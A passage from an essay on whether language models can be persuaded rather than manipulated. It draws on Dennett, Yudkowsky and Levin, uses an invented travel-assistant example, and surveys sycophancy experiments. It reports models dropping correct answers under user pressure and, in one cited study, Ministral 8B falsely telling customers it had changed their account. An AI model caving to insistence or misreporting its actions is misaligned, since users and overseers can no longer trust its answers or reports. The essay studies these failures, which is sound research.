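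Brandom's followers can fairly say that people learn to follow arguments by growing up among others who correct them. If so, a history of correction may be necessary for acquiring the ability, but it doesn't follow that one needs a social standing each time one uses it. A model is also corrected a great deal in training. Sambrotta's description of that training doesn't settle whether the model learns to follow an argument or only to imitate someone who can, so finding out requires examining the model.

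Answerability makes a practical difference to persuasion, because people who give a reason often try to live up to it afterwards. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* uses this tendency to deny that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. A manager who says that she hired Ana for her Portuguese will find it awkward to ignore the next applicant's Portuguese. A language model can keep to an earlier statement while that statement is in its context, but it usually starts a new conversation without the statement unless the developers have given it a memory. Somebody who persuades the travel assistant on Monday may have to do it again on Tuesday. The persuasion is short-lived but can still be real, much as it can be for people with severe amnesia.

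### A test for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, tries to make commitment observable through a test that doesn't depend on first finding beliefs or consciousness inside a machine. An experimenter chooses a goal and works out what limits the system's performance, such as its memory, time or information. She then changes one of these limits and watches whether the system changes its approach to do as well as its new circumstances allow. Fleig-Goldstein calls this ability "meta-reflection", and holds that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this ability with respect to that goal.

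Commitments vary in strength. One vegan eats meat if she is starving or if refusing would offend a host, while another does so only if she is starving. Let F(X) be the set of conditions under which person X abandons the goal. Then A is more committed than B if F(A) is a proper subset of F(B), meaning that B abandons the goal in every condition where A does and in at least one more. By this measure the second vegan is more committed. If one person abandons the goal only when starving and another only to avoid giving offence, neither set contains the other, so the definition doesn't rank them.

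A misleading message counts as a changed limit. Fleig-Goldstein reports that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, often added 3 and 3 correctly but then agreed that the answer was 7 when the user said so. Its successor, GPT-4, stuck to 6. He takes this as a sign that GPT-4 had a genuine though limited commitment to rational norms. He contrasts GPT-4 with image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when users complained, and then drew another elephant, though newer generators do better.

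GPT-4's firmness is weaker evidence than Fleig-Goldstein suggests, because a program that ignored every correction would also have stuck to 6. The experimenter also needs to try a true correction and see whether the model accepts it. Fleig-Goldstein's definition requires accepting true corrections if the goal is to be right, since a system that rejects good information isn't doing as well as it could.

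His definition also lets in some odd cases. He says a toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it fetched more bread when it ran out and ordered some online when the bread box was empty. He allows that a stream finding its way downhill might have a very weak commitment too. He also counts someone who recycles only to fool people into trusting him as committed to recycling, as part of a larger plan to deceive them. So the test can show how firmly a system pursues something without showing that it sees any reason to. The test is still useful for thinking about persuasion, because a cancelled train matters only to a system that is trying to get someone somewhere. If the assistant keeps looking for a way to get the user there when its search tool breaks and when it has less time, the cancellation is relevant to a goal it is really pursuing.

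### Whether a reason must be felt

The other proposed requirement is consciousness. Kenneth Einar Himma argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require it. Carissa Véliz, in "Moral Zombies" (2021), argued that algorithms can't act for moral reasons because they feel nothing. She says that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like. In her view, giving a system without feelings a list of values with numbers attached doesn't enable it to value anything. Williamson, as described earlier, made consciousness part of the kind of rationality he thought mechanism would rule out.

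Véliz's argument is strongest for reasons that are about feelings. Someone who had never felt anything would miss a lot if a friend told him not to press on a bruise because it hurts. But a person born unable to feel physical pain can still learn not to press on other people's bruises, and can do it for their sake. Véliz can reply that such a person still knows what distress is like. But a train cancellation is a fact about a timetable, not about a feeling, so an argument that starts from pain doesn't show that the travel assistant must feel something to grasp the cancellation.

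People are nearly always conscious when others persuade them, but they aren't always conscious of the reasoning. A juror may go to bed convinced that the defendant is guilty and wake up with her mind changed by yesterday's evidence about the broken lock, though she never felt herself grasp its importance. If she can cite the lock, and would still think the defendant guilty without that evidence, we would normally say that the evidence persuaded her. Someone who thinks consciousness is essential to persuasion can reply that she was a conscious person all along, and that the evidence could mean something to her only because she was.

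Those who deny that grasping a reason must involve feeling usually start with what grasping a reason does. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use desire as an example. On some theories, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, but on others it means being disposed to bring it about, which is a disposition a system could have without feeling anything. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness that animals have, from sapience, the ability to understand concepts and reason with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that Simonelli (2026) defends a version of inferentialism on which an AI system could have sapience without sentience. Sambrotta is more cautious and warns that nobody can infer either one from a system's output alone.

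Suppose two assistants, one conscious and one not, read the notice, go through the same steps and recommend the bus. Each would have stayed with the train if the notice had been about a different one. Saying that only the conscious assistant was persuaded wouldn't help anybody predict what either would do or find the argument that would change its answer. The difference in consciousness might still matter enormously for how people ought to treat them.

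Requiring consciousness also wouldn't restore the original argument. Many people who require it accept that brains are physical, so they can't rule out programs merely because programs are mechanisms. Searle thought the right physical processes cause consciousness and running a program doesn't. Functionalists think the right organisation is enough. Researchers have no agreed way to tell who is right. Anyone who makes consciousness a condition of persuasion should therefore say that we don't know whether anybody has ever persuaded a program, which is much weaker than saying that nobody can.

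## What separates persuading a mechanism from manipulating it

The cancellation notice and the meaningless string both act causally on the travel assistant's mechanism. So if one persuades the assistant and the other manipulates it, the difference must lie in how each produces its effect.

### Information and short circuits

Dennett takes up this question in the last two sections of *Mechanism and Responsibility*. He begins with Anscombe's remark that, roughly speaking, arguing against something establishes it as a reason. A causal chain can't hear, so in one sense nobody can argue against it, but Dennett says that presenting an argument can still affect one. A spoken argument moves the air, the air moves the listener's eardrums, and changes follow deep in the brain. The argument won't alter the path of a cannonball, but people's senses respond to the sort of energy that speech carries.

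So the fact that a man's behaviour had causes doesn't show that nobody could have argued him out of it. An attempt would have been one of the causes, and he might have acted differently. An engineer could trace every step by which the travel assistant came to recommend the 3 pm train without learning what it would have done with a cancellation notice. Dennett, borrowing from MacKay, makes a related point about prediction. Somebody might be able to predict everything you will do, but telling you all of it would give your brain a new input and so change the situation the predictions were about.

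Words can affect a person without their meaning playing any part. Dennett imagines sneaking up behind someone and yelling "flinch, please!" in his ear. The man flinches, but he hasn't complied with a request, because he would have flinched just as much at "pineapple" or "whatever you do, don't flinch". Compliance has causes too, but the flinch differs because the yell short-circuited the intricate path by which requests normally take effect. Dennett thinks the crucial point in judging responsibility is whether inputs had their effects "as inputs of information or by short-circuit", and the same distinction suits persuasion.

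A swindler who shows someone a forged contract manipulates him in the everyday sense, but the victim still reads the contract, believes it and acts sensibly on that belief. Dennett says the forger has exploited the victim's reasoning without tampering with it. He thinks even the forger's malice doesn't matter, since a driver who crosses a junction because a storm has carried away the stop sign has the same excuse as the victim. If the travel assistant can hold beliefs, a user who shows it a forged cancellation notice deceives it by persuading it.

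A neurosurgeon who rewired a man's brain to give him a new belief would be tampering. Dennett adds a case without surgery, in which a scientist who knew enough about the man's brain might discover that flashing the letters of the alphabet at him at a certain speed made him believe that Mao is God. The letters reach him through his eyes, as a newspaper would, but any sense they make to him plays no part in producing the belief. They are like the meaningless string, which also arrives through the same channel as ordinary messages.

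### Planting a belief

Philosophers disagreed about whether the surgeon's project made sense. MacIntyre thought that causing someone to change his beliefs by brainwashing or drugs was "not a possible concept". Antony Flew objected that this would make the conditioning in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* nonsensical rather than nightmarish. Dennett tries to settle the disagreement with three stories about Tom, an only child who wakes up believing that he has an older brother in Cleveland.

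- Somebody at a party asks Tom for his brother's name. He can't recall a name, a face or a single shared experience, and he quickly realises that he is an only child.
- Tom answers "Sam" and tells stories about their childhood, because the brainwashers gave him a large stock of false beliefs and wiped out the true ones that conflicted.
- Tom says that he knows he is an only child and that he has an older brother in Cleveland, and the contradiction doesn't bother him.

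Dennett concludes that nobody can simply implant a belief. In his view, a belief is something a person has endorsed, actively or by letting it stand, because it fits with the rest of what he believes. If a surgeon plants a single belief, the patient will abandon it when he examines it, unless the surgeon has also wrecked the patient's ability to reason.

This probably claims too much. People never examine most of their beliefs, so if nobody asked Tom about his brother, his belief would seem ordinary apart from its strange origin. But the stories do show that what causes a belief can differ from what sustains it. Brainwashers made Tom believe that Sam exists, and he still believes it because it fits everything else he remembers. Someone might now persuade him otherwise by showing him a birth register, even though he didn't acquire the belief through persuasion.

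An engineer who edited the travel assistant's weights to favour the bus could get any of three results. The assistant might recommend the bus, then check the timetable when a user asked why and switch back to recommending the train. It might have a consistent but false picture of all the afternoon's trains. Or it might say that the 3 pm train is running and is the quickest and cheapest way to travel, yet still say that the user must take the bus. The engineer hasn't persuaded the assistant in any of these cases, but only in the last would it be useless for a user to argue with it.

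### Why an argument needs a mechanism

Mechanism may be a requirement for persuasion, rather than the obstacle that the argument against persuading programs takes it to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, gives a reason to think so in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He rejects the idea that some argument could convince every possible mind, including any AI. Suppose that a transistor in some mind puts out +3 volts when the mind assents to an argument. An engineer could build a very similar mind in which, at that moment, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts. For the same argument to convince this mind too, a little blue woman whom nobody had built would have to appear and strangle the little grey man.

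Yudkowsky thinks people find such arguments believable because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reads the program's code and can overrule it. But the code is the AI, not advice the AI receives, and if someone removed all of it, what remained would be no more open to argument than a rock. He concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

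Lewis Carroll made a similar point in 1895 with a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts some premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on for ever. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to a conclusion without adding another premise to justify the step. In a physical reasoner, a mechanism has to make that move.

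The same evidence can affect two minds differently even when both reason well. In Yudkowsky's example, someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next ball is red at (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r red balls in n draws, which here is 5/7. Another mind could follow the laws of probability just as strictly but arrive at 2/7 because it started with a different belief about the barrel.

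An argument can be valid even if some listeners reject it, because validity requires only that the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. The little grey man can therefore prevent assent to a valid argument without making it invalid. In the comments on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, one reader observes that people can define validity and soundness in formal terms. Yudkowsky's conclusion is compatible with this, because he says that validity can't rest on an argument's power to convince every physically possible mind.

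Another commenter doubts that anyone ever believed some arguments would convince every mind. The serious view, he or she says, is that some arguments would convince any sufficiently rational mind. That is fair, but it is nearly true by definition if being rational partly means accepting good arguments. A third commenter imagines an uploaded copy of himself with a device attached that resets it whenever it hears a certain question. He would call the upload a mind and the device something outside it. One could say the same of the little grey man, and one could likewise ignore the bus company's secret filter when asking how the travel assistant reasons.

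Yudkowsky's argument helps answer premise 2, the claim that reasons don't produce a change if physical causes fully produce it. A mind without any mechanism couldn't respond to reasons. But the man whom flashing letters convince that Mao is divine also has a mechanism that makes him respond that way. Persuasion and short circuits both require a mechanism that responds to the input. Persuasion also requires the mechanism to respond to what the input means and what follows from it.

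### A scale from rewiring to reasoning

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Michael Levin (2022) places systems along an "axis of persuadability" according to the methods that work on them, and marks four points on it. The only way to change what a mechanical clock does is to alter its parts. A thermostat has a setting, so its owner can change the temperature of a house without knowing how the thermostat controls the furnace. A trainer can change an animal's behaviour with rewards and punishments and leave the animal to reorganise its own brain. Human beings are at the far end, where a rational argument can transform their plans and values.

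The further along the scale a system is, the less a person needs to know about its insides. Levin thinks that neither a system's origin nor its material determines its place on the scale. Researchers have to find out by experiment which method gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. Someone who puts a thermostat too far along credits it with hopes and dreams, while someone who puts an animal too far back has to try to manage its cells one by one, which is hopeless. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023), which uses the same scale, holds that overestimating a system is no worse than underestimating it, because both mistakes make people less effective at dealing with it.

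Levin's "persuadability" covers all of these methods, so it is much broader than persuasion. Several of them can work on the same system. Engineers can edit a language model's weights, give it standing instructions, train it with rewards or type an argument to it. Dennett noticed that this was becoming true of people too. He wrote that until fairly recently, the only method generally known to be effective in getting people to do something was to treat them as persons, and that even threats, bribes and lies relied on the victim's rationality. Hypnosis, drugs and brain surgery gave would-be controllers a real alternative.

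Low effort can't be what distinguishes persuasion from the other methods. A meaningless string of forty characters might move the travel assistant with less effort than a carefully written argument, and whoever pasted it in wouldn't need to know how the assistant works. Levin says that persuasion requires a system to understand arguments and be moved by them, "not merely triggered by signals". But measuring effort and control won't show whether a system has done so.

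### Four tests

A better way to find out is to change the message and see what happens to the answer. If the notice works as information, its effect should have four properties.

1. *Paraphrase.* The effect survives when somebody gives the same information in different words.
2. *Retraction.* The effect goes away when somebody withdraws the information.
3. *Irrelevant variant.* A similar message that has no bearing on the question doesn't produce the effect.
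4. *Spread.* Related conclusions change as well.

The table applies the first three to the travel assistant, using only invented figures. The share of the effect that remains is (v − b)/(m − b), where b is the chance of "bus" before any message, m the chance after the original message, and v the chance after the changed one.

| What the assistant has read | Notice: chance of "bus" | Share of effect | String: chance of "bus" | Share of effect |
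|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| The original message | 0.92 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% |
| A reworded version | 0.90 | 98% | 0.11 | 1% |
| The original and a retraction | 0.13 | 4% | 0.90 | 99% |
| A notice about another line | 0.12 | 2% | no counterpart | no counterpart |

The originals are almost equally effective, so the size of the change alone doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a user mistakes the meaningless string for shorthand meaning that buses have comfortable seats, and rewords it in plain English. The reworded version has almost no effect, and telling the assistant that the seats are uncomfortable doesn't undo the effect of the original string, so the string doesn't work by informing the assistant about seats.

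The figures are also evidence against the shortcut of looking for "cancelled" near "train". A notice that the operator has cancelled trains on another line contains both words, so the shortcut would have given "bus" a high probability there, but the actual probability was 0.12. The shortcut would probably have given "bus" a high probability after the retraction too.

Retraction is one way to try to talk someone out of a belief, which Dennett thought may be the only way to find out whether they hold a true belief rationally. He asks whether a surgeon who made hardened criminals believe in honesty would have turned them into responsible citizens or zombies. It is hard to tell, because people rarely meet good evidence against a true belief. Likewise, if the assistant correctly believes that the 3 pm isn't running, a researcher has to test that belief with a false report that it is.

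None of these tests is decisive by itself. A reworded message can lose some of its effect for a good reason, for example if the original was an official notice and the new version sounds like a rumour. The 4% that remains after the retraction might also be sensible, since a train that the operator cancelled and reinstated within an hour may not be very dependable. And if the assistant looked for a bus and found that it was cheaper than the train, it should keep recommending the bus after the train is running again.

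An assistant that only tried to agree with its user could pass the first three tests without keeping track of the trains. People who report a cancellation usually want to hear about the bus, and people who withdraw the report usually want the train back. A further test could have a user mention the cancellation and then say she is looking forward to taking the 3 pm. Another could check whether the news changes the assistant's other responses. An assistant that has taken in the news should refuse to sell a ticket for the 3 pm, drop any connecting train that depends on it and warn the next passenger who asks about it. It shouldn't treat trains on unaffected lines as doubtful. In the story where Tom can't name his brother, his new belief fails because it has hardly any links to his other beliefs and actions.

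### Framing and feeling

People don't always pass these tests either. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, who wants every treatment that might extend her life. Her doctor thinks one expensive treatment would be wasted on her. He knows she would insist on it if he said that 90% of patients survive, so he tells her that 10% die. She decides the treatment is too risky. The two statements give the same information, so her decision fails the paraphrase test.

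But she understood that patients sometimes die of the treatment, and she would presumably have ignored a figure that had nothing to do with it. Her response depended partly on the information and partly on the doctor's choice of words. Some defenders of such framing point out that a doctor has to mention one of the two figures first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to bumping into people on a crowded underground train. Some bumping is inevitable, but that doesn't entitle a passenger to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, every message to a travel assistant has to be worded somehow, but that doesn't make all wordings equally innocent.

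In *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, Dow (2019) wants to hold both that persuasion should give people grounds that help to justify their conclusion and that it needn't be dispassionate. He rejects the common view that emotions push reason aside, which can make appeals to emotion look like ways of bypassing reason. His two claims fit together if emotions can themselves be justified and can serve as premises. Anger at a man, for instance, presents him as having done something wrong. Aristotle advised speakers who wanted to anger an audience to learn whom people get angry with and on what grounds, and then to show that their opponents fitted the description.

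Dow's main example is Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech in Akron, Ohio, for women's rights. She invited admiration for the work women did, indignation at how men treated them and ridicule of the opposition. Few people would say she should have left all this out. Different feelings also favour different conclusions, as when hostility inclines a jury towards a guilty verdict and sympathy inclines it the other way. Dow therefore rejects what he calls a "coffee and cigarettes" view, on which emotion merely wakes an audience up.

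A user might write to the travel assistant in great distress because she will miss her father's funeral if she arrives after six. If the assistant starts looking for taxis, a researcher can test why by sending a calm version of the same message and then a distressed one that gives no reason for hurrying. The assistant has responded to a reason to the extent that mentioning the funeral changes what it does. The distress may fairly count too, since it is evidence of how much the journey matters to her.

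Emotion can also give a real consideration too much weight. Gorin describes officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law, knowing that anxious people will give their own safety too much weight. The public still responds to what the law is supposed to do, and wouldn't accept a law about fishing on the same grounds. Paraphrase and retraction tests would show that content matters, but not that people had given it the right weight. Testing that would require varying the size of the danger and seeing whether support for the law varied with it.

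### Choosing what to mention

Carefully chosen true information can mislead people. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. She believes her position is true and justified, but she knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against it. She leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him, and he has no compelling reason to expect this. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it is usually wrong. It fails his "sunlight test" because it wouldn't work if Bob knew about it and had to agree. He exempts people such as lawyers and salespeople, whom everyone expects to present one side.

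The same could happen to the travel assistant. A representative of the bus company might truthfully report that the 3 pm train isn't running but leave out that the operator has put on a replacement at 3.10. The assistant then recommends the bus, and its response to the report could pass all four tests. If a user later mentions the replacement train, the assistant goes back to recommending the railway. So the selective report, like the forged contract, worked through the assistant's reasoning, which makes it both persuasion and, in the everyday sense, manipulation.

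Gorin goes further and argues that someone can manipulate people using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie. He first spends two months giving her sensible advice and true information to win her trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin quotes Claudia Mills, who says that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and he points out that good reasons can be very effective for this purpose.

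Gorin's examples are convincing, but the speaker's plan is what makes them manipulative. The friend follows the advice because it is good, as she would if an honest man had given it. Many people who type arguments into a chatbot also have a manipulator's attitude towards reasons, since they are only looking for words that will get the output they want. Whether those words work as reasons still depends on what happens in the chatbot.

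### Taking somebody's word for it

If a station guard tells the assistant that no trains are running, his word is evidence even without an explanation, because he is in a position to know. The assistant can rely on his authority to recommend the bus and still be thinking for itself, since the passenger who believed the cancellation notice also relied on someone's word.

The tests need a small change here because the speaker's identity is part of the evidence. A researcher can attribute the same statement to a guard, to a tourist who arrived this morning and to a guard at a station on another line, and can later add that the first guard was an actor in costume. If the assistant's confidence rises and falls with how much the speaker is likely to know, authority is working as information. If the phrase "official announcement" sends the assistant to the bus no matter who wrote it or what else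 the message contains, the phrase is working much more like the yell in the man's ear.

Instructions are harder to classify. Suppose the developers tell the assistant to recommend the bus for the rest of the day, and it does. The instruction gives no evidence about trains, so it shouldn't persuade the assistant that the 3 pm train isn't running. But it might give the assistant a reason to recommend the bus, as an employee has some reason to do what her manager asks. The developers have persuaded the assistant if it understands the instruction as such a reason and would, for example, stop following it if it learned that an impostor had sent it. They haven't persuaded it if they trained it to obey a certain form of words whatever else it knows.

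### A table that gives the right answers

Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a stored list, would pass all four tests if its programmers had anticipated them. Any fixed set of questions has this weakness. A travel assistant with 500 stored answers could answer a published set of 500 questions perfectly and fail on the next one, so researchers need to keep writing new ones. Any table that somebody could build for open-ended conversation would eventually fail a new question, but this doesn't show that an ideal table would be open to persuasion.

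The entries in a simple table are independent of one another, so an engineer could change the reply to a cancellation notice in English without changing the reply to the same notice in Portuguese. But if both notices put the assistant into a single inner state that represents there being no 3 pm train, disturbing that state should change its replies to both notices, along with its refusal to sell tickets. So the right way to distinguish a reasoner from a table is to intervene inside the system as well as on its input.

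A real system could be a mixture of the two. It might have memorised answers to common questions about cancellations and work out the rest, just as a person remembers that seven eights are 56 but has to calculate 17 times 23. It may still be possible to reason with a system that has memorised an answer. Someone who knows the multiplication table by heart can still check an entry if given a reason to doubt it.

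### Where the line falls

Dennett writes as if an input has its effect either as information or by short circuit, whereas Levin describes a continuum. They differ partly because Dennett is discussing particular influences and Levin is discussing kinds of system. But particular influences can also be mixed, as Ms Jackson's decision shows. If the reworded notice had raised the chance of "bus" only to 0.60, again an invented figure, about 61% of the effect would have remained. This would suggest that the assistant responded mostly to the information and partly to the original wording. The percentage wouldn't divide the effect exactly between them, though, because wording and information can interact.

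Persuasion therefore comes in degrees. An influence can depend more or less on what a message means, spread to more or fewer related conclusions, and be more or less proportionate to the strength of the reason. No exact point separates manipulation from persuasion, but some cases are clear. The yell in the ear and the surgeon's rewiring are short circuits, while an accurate notice that a careful reader understands and weighs is not.

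How much sensitivity to require depends on what someone wants to know. A user asking about this afternoon's trains can tolerate an assistant that is slightly swayed by phrasing. A bank considering letting the assistant make payments has to worry about a rare string that bypasses its reasoning, even if it responds well to ordinary reasons. Knowing that the assistant is a mechanism doesn't settle the question for either of them, because the notice and the string act on the same mechanism but get opposite results on the tests.

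## What experiments on language models show

The travel assistant's test results above are made up, but researchers have run similar tests on real language models, mostly with trivia, logic puzzles and sums. Much of this work concerns "sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear and to give way when they object. Neither a model that gives way to everyone nor one that never changes its answer is responding to reasons, so the most useful experiments give a model both good and bad grounds for changing its answer and compare the results.

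### Evidence against insistence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with four small models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered questions about general knowledge, popular misconceptions and mathematics, and judged whether factual claims were true. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When a model answered wrongly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer, such as an encyclopedia paragraph or a worked solution. In another condition, the user presented the same note as their own opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

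| Model | Gave up a right answer under insistence | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected a wrong answer after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers under insistence more often than they corrected wrong ones after seeing evidence. Qwen3 did much better. On mathematical problems, insistence overturned only 3.9% of its right answers, while a worked solution corrected 67.3% of its wrong ones. Qwen3 therefore came close to passing the irrelevant-variant test. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because they come from different questions and a model's wrong answers may be easier to change than its right ones.

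All four models corrected fewer mistakes when the note was presented as the user's opinion than when it was attributed to a reference work. The information was the same, so the drop looks like a partial failure of the paraphrase test, though some of it may reflect reasonable trust in a reference work over a stranger.

After reading a note, a model might also correct a mistake just by copying the answer from it. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested this in several open models by separating what a user does, such as objecting or asking again, from any answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B made 81 mistakes that it repeated when the user asked again. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing, but stating a plausible wrong answer also overturned many right answers. A single sentence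 of retrieved evidence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent mistakes if it contained the right answer, and at most 12% if it didn't.

These models may be using a shortcut like looking for "cancelled" near "train". But a sentence that doesn't contain the answer often gives little support for it, in which case a good reasoner would ignore it too. Researchers could learn more by trying sentences that imply the right answer without naming it, and others that name an answer only to reject it.

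Few experiments compare sound and unsound arguments for the same claim. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) comes fairly close. It examines how models respond when a user rebuts their answers. Another model scored the reasoning in 319 pairs of original answers and rebuttals, giving each answer and rebuttal a mark out of 25. Successful rebuttals scored on average 0.89 points higher than the answers they replaced. Models were also less likely to accept a rebuttal if their original answer was right. But detailed reasoning made them easier to sway, even when it led to a wrong conclusion. So models seem to be influenced both by the quality of an argument and by the mere appearance of one. A stricter experiment would introduce an error into one step of a sound argument and test whether the model still accepted the conclusion.

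*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gave models real arguments that had either changed a person's mind or failed to, and found only slight agreement between models and people about which ones worked. The disagreement depended on how the argument was written and what persuasive strategy it used, but not on the type of claim. The low agreement suggests that people shouldn't assume an argument that convinced a model would convince them. It doesn't show whether models or people responded better to reasons, since an argument can change a person's mind without being good.

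### Telling a right user from a wrong one

A model that is open to persuasion should give way more often to users who are right than to users who are wrong. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for this in *Correction or Manipulation?*. They chose questions that a model answered the same way every time, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then told the model to switch to a wrong answer if it had been right, or to the right answer if it had been wrong. The user never gave an argument, and used the same wording whether right or wrong, except for the proposed answer and the titles of any books cited.

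Their analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of conversations in which a model gives way to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong, and a negative c means it gives way easily. Suppose one model gives way to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones. Its d′ is 1.68 and its c is 0. A second model gives way to 98% of right users and 90% of wrong ones. It accepts more good corrections, but its d′ is only 0.77 and its c is −1.67.

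Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro discriminated well, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96% of the time, regardless of who was right.

The user gave no argument, so the GPT-6 models can't have done this by following one. They may have processed the question again and checked whether the proposed answer fitted. Similarly, a user who tells the travel assistant to check the 3 pm train again gives it no evidence about the train, but may get it to look at some. Alternatively, the questions a model had got wrong may have been harder, which made its answers to them easier to change.

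Citing a textbook that the model couldn't consult made five of the seven models give way more easily. It also made DeepSeek and the Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones, even though the books were real when the user was right and fictitious when the user was wrong. For these four models, a citation seems to have lowered resistance more than it informed. Stronger wording had little effect on most models and made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

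Whether a model gives way also depends heavily on what it can check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, then had a user push an answer three times. When a question had a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. Some of these questions were logic puzzles, such as working out which pet the Dane owns, and a program calculated the fewest clues needed to rule out the user's answer. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, but in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. On the harder puzzles, they gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't.

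In a retest with maximum reasoning, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, never abandoned an answer to a puzzle when someone objected. GPT-5.6 Luna more likely kept its answers because it had worked them out than because it had merely become stubborn, since reasoning also raised the share of harder puzzles it solved before any objection from 24.4% to 98.1%.

Yang and colleagues also had the user add either a fallacy, such as an appeal to popularity, or an emotional appeal. Plain repetition of the answer succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, mostly on the first attempt. Repetition with a fallacy succeeded in 12.9%, and repetition with an emotional appeal in 13.2%. Adding a bad argument did not make repetition more effective, which counts against the idea that any persuasive-sounding text will sway a model.

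It can be reasonable to give way on a puzzle one can't solve, just as a passenger who can't read the departure board may reasonably believe someone who sounds sure of what it says. Consistent with this, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that models are easier to sway when their first answer was wrong, though they also abandon some right ones. An agent that has the facts in front of it doesn't have this excuse. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which a model assessing sales leads believed a salesperson with a stake in the outcome in nearly every case where the company's own records contradicted the salesperson. The same paper notes that, on recent benchmarks, the newest models yield less to users than earlier ones did.

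Basta and colleagues also had their seven models act as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five models never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, whatever pressure the customer applied, and they acted on at least 98% of confirmed requests. They included Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up nearly every right answer in the other experiment. These models responded to the confirmation, as they should, but a single line of ordinary code could do the same, so the result shows reliability more than reasoning. Another model, Ministral 8B, told customers in 20.0% of confirmed cases that it had made a change when it hadn't. It failed the spread test because what it said didn't fit what it had done.

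### Training a model to accept good corrections

Training a model only to resist pressure can make it worse at learning from others. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to teach models both to resist persuasion when they should and to accept it when they should. They had pairs of models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each point. Replies scored higher if they gave the right answer or led to more right answers later. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, with equal numbers of examples where the model was right to resist and where it was right to accept.

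Without extra training, Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation in 60.8% of cases when an opponent argued for it. Training it only to accept persuasion raised this to 85.8%, training it only to resist lowered it to 15.1%, and training it to do both, called balanced training, lowered it to 22.7%. When a user told the original model "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After balanced training, the same challenge hardly changed its accuracy. On a mixture of good and bad corrections, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

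A trained model's decision to switch depended mainly on the probabilities it assigned to its current answer and the proposed one, not on how confident the other speaker sounded. This is a sensible way to handle a bare claim, but it would work less well when someone offers a sound argument for a surprising conclusion, because such an argument can show that an unlikely answer is right. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model better at choosing when to switch, but not that the model learned to assess arguments.

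It is also hard to make a model resist pressure and still accept good corrections. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on factual questions. It then gave up right answers less often, by 32.9 percentage points, but it also corrected its mistakes less often after seeing evidence, by 53.7 points. Training on both goals together helped, although every model still showed a trade-off on at least one set of questions. Basta and colleagues found a similar problem with instructions. When they told Llama 3.3 70B to change an answer only for reasons that held up on a second look, a claim of expertise from a wrong user succeeded in 11% of conversations instead of 97%, but the same claim from a right user succeeded in only 38% instead of 99%. Developers can evidently make a model more or less willing to change its answers without making it much better at changing them only when it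 should.

### The reasons a model gives

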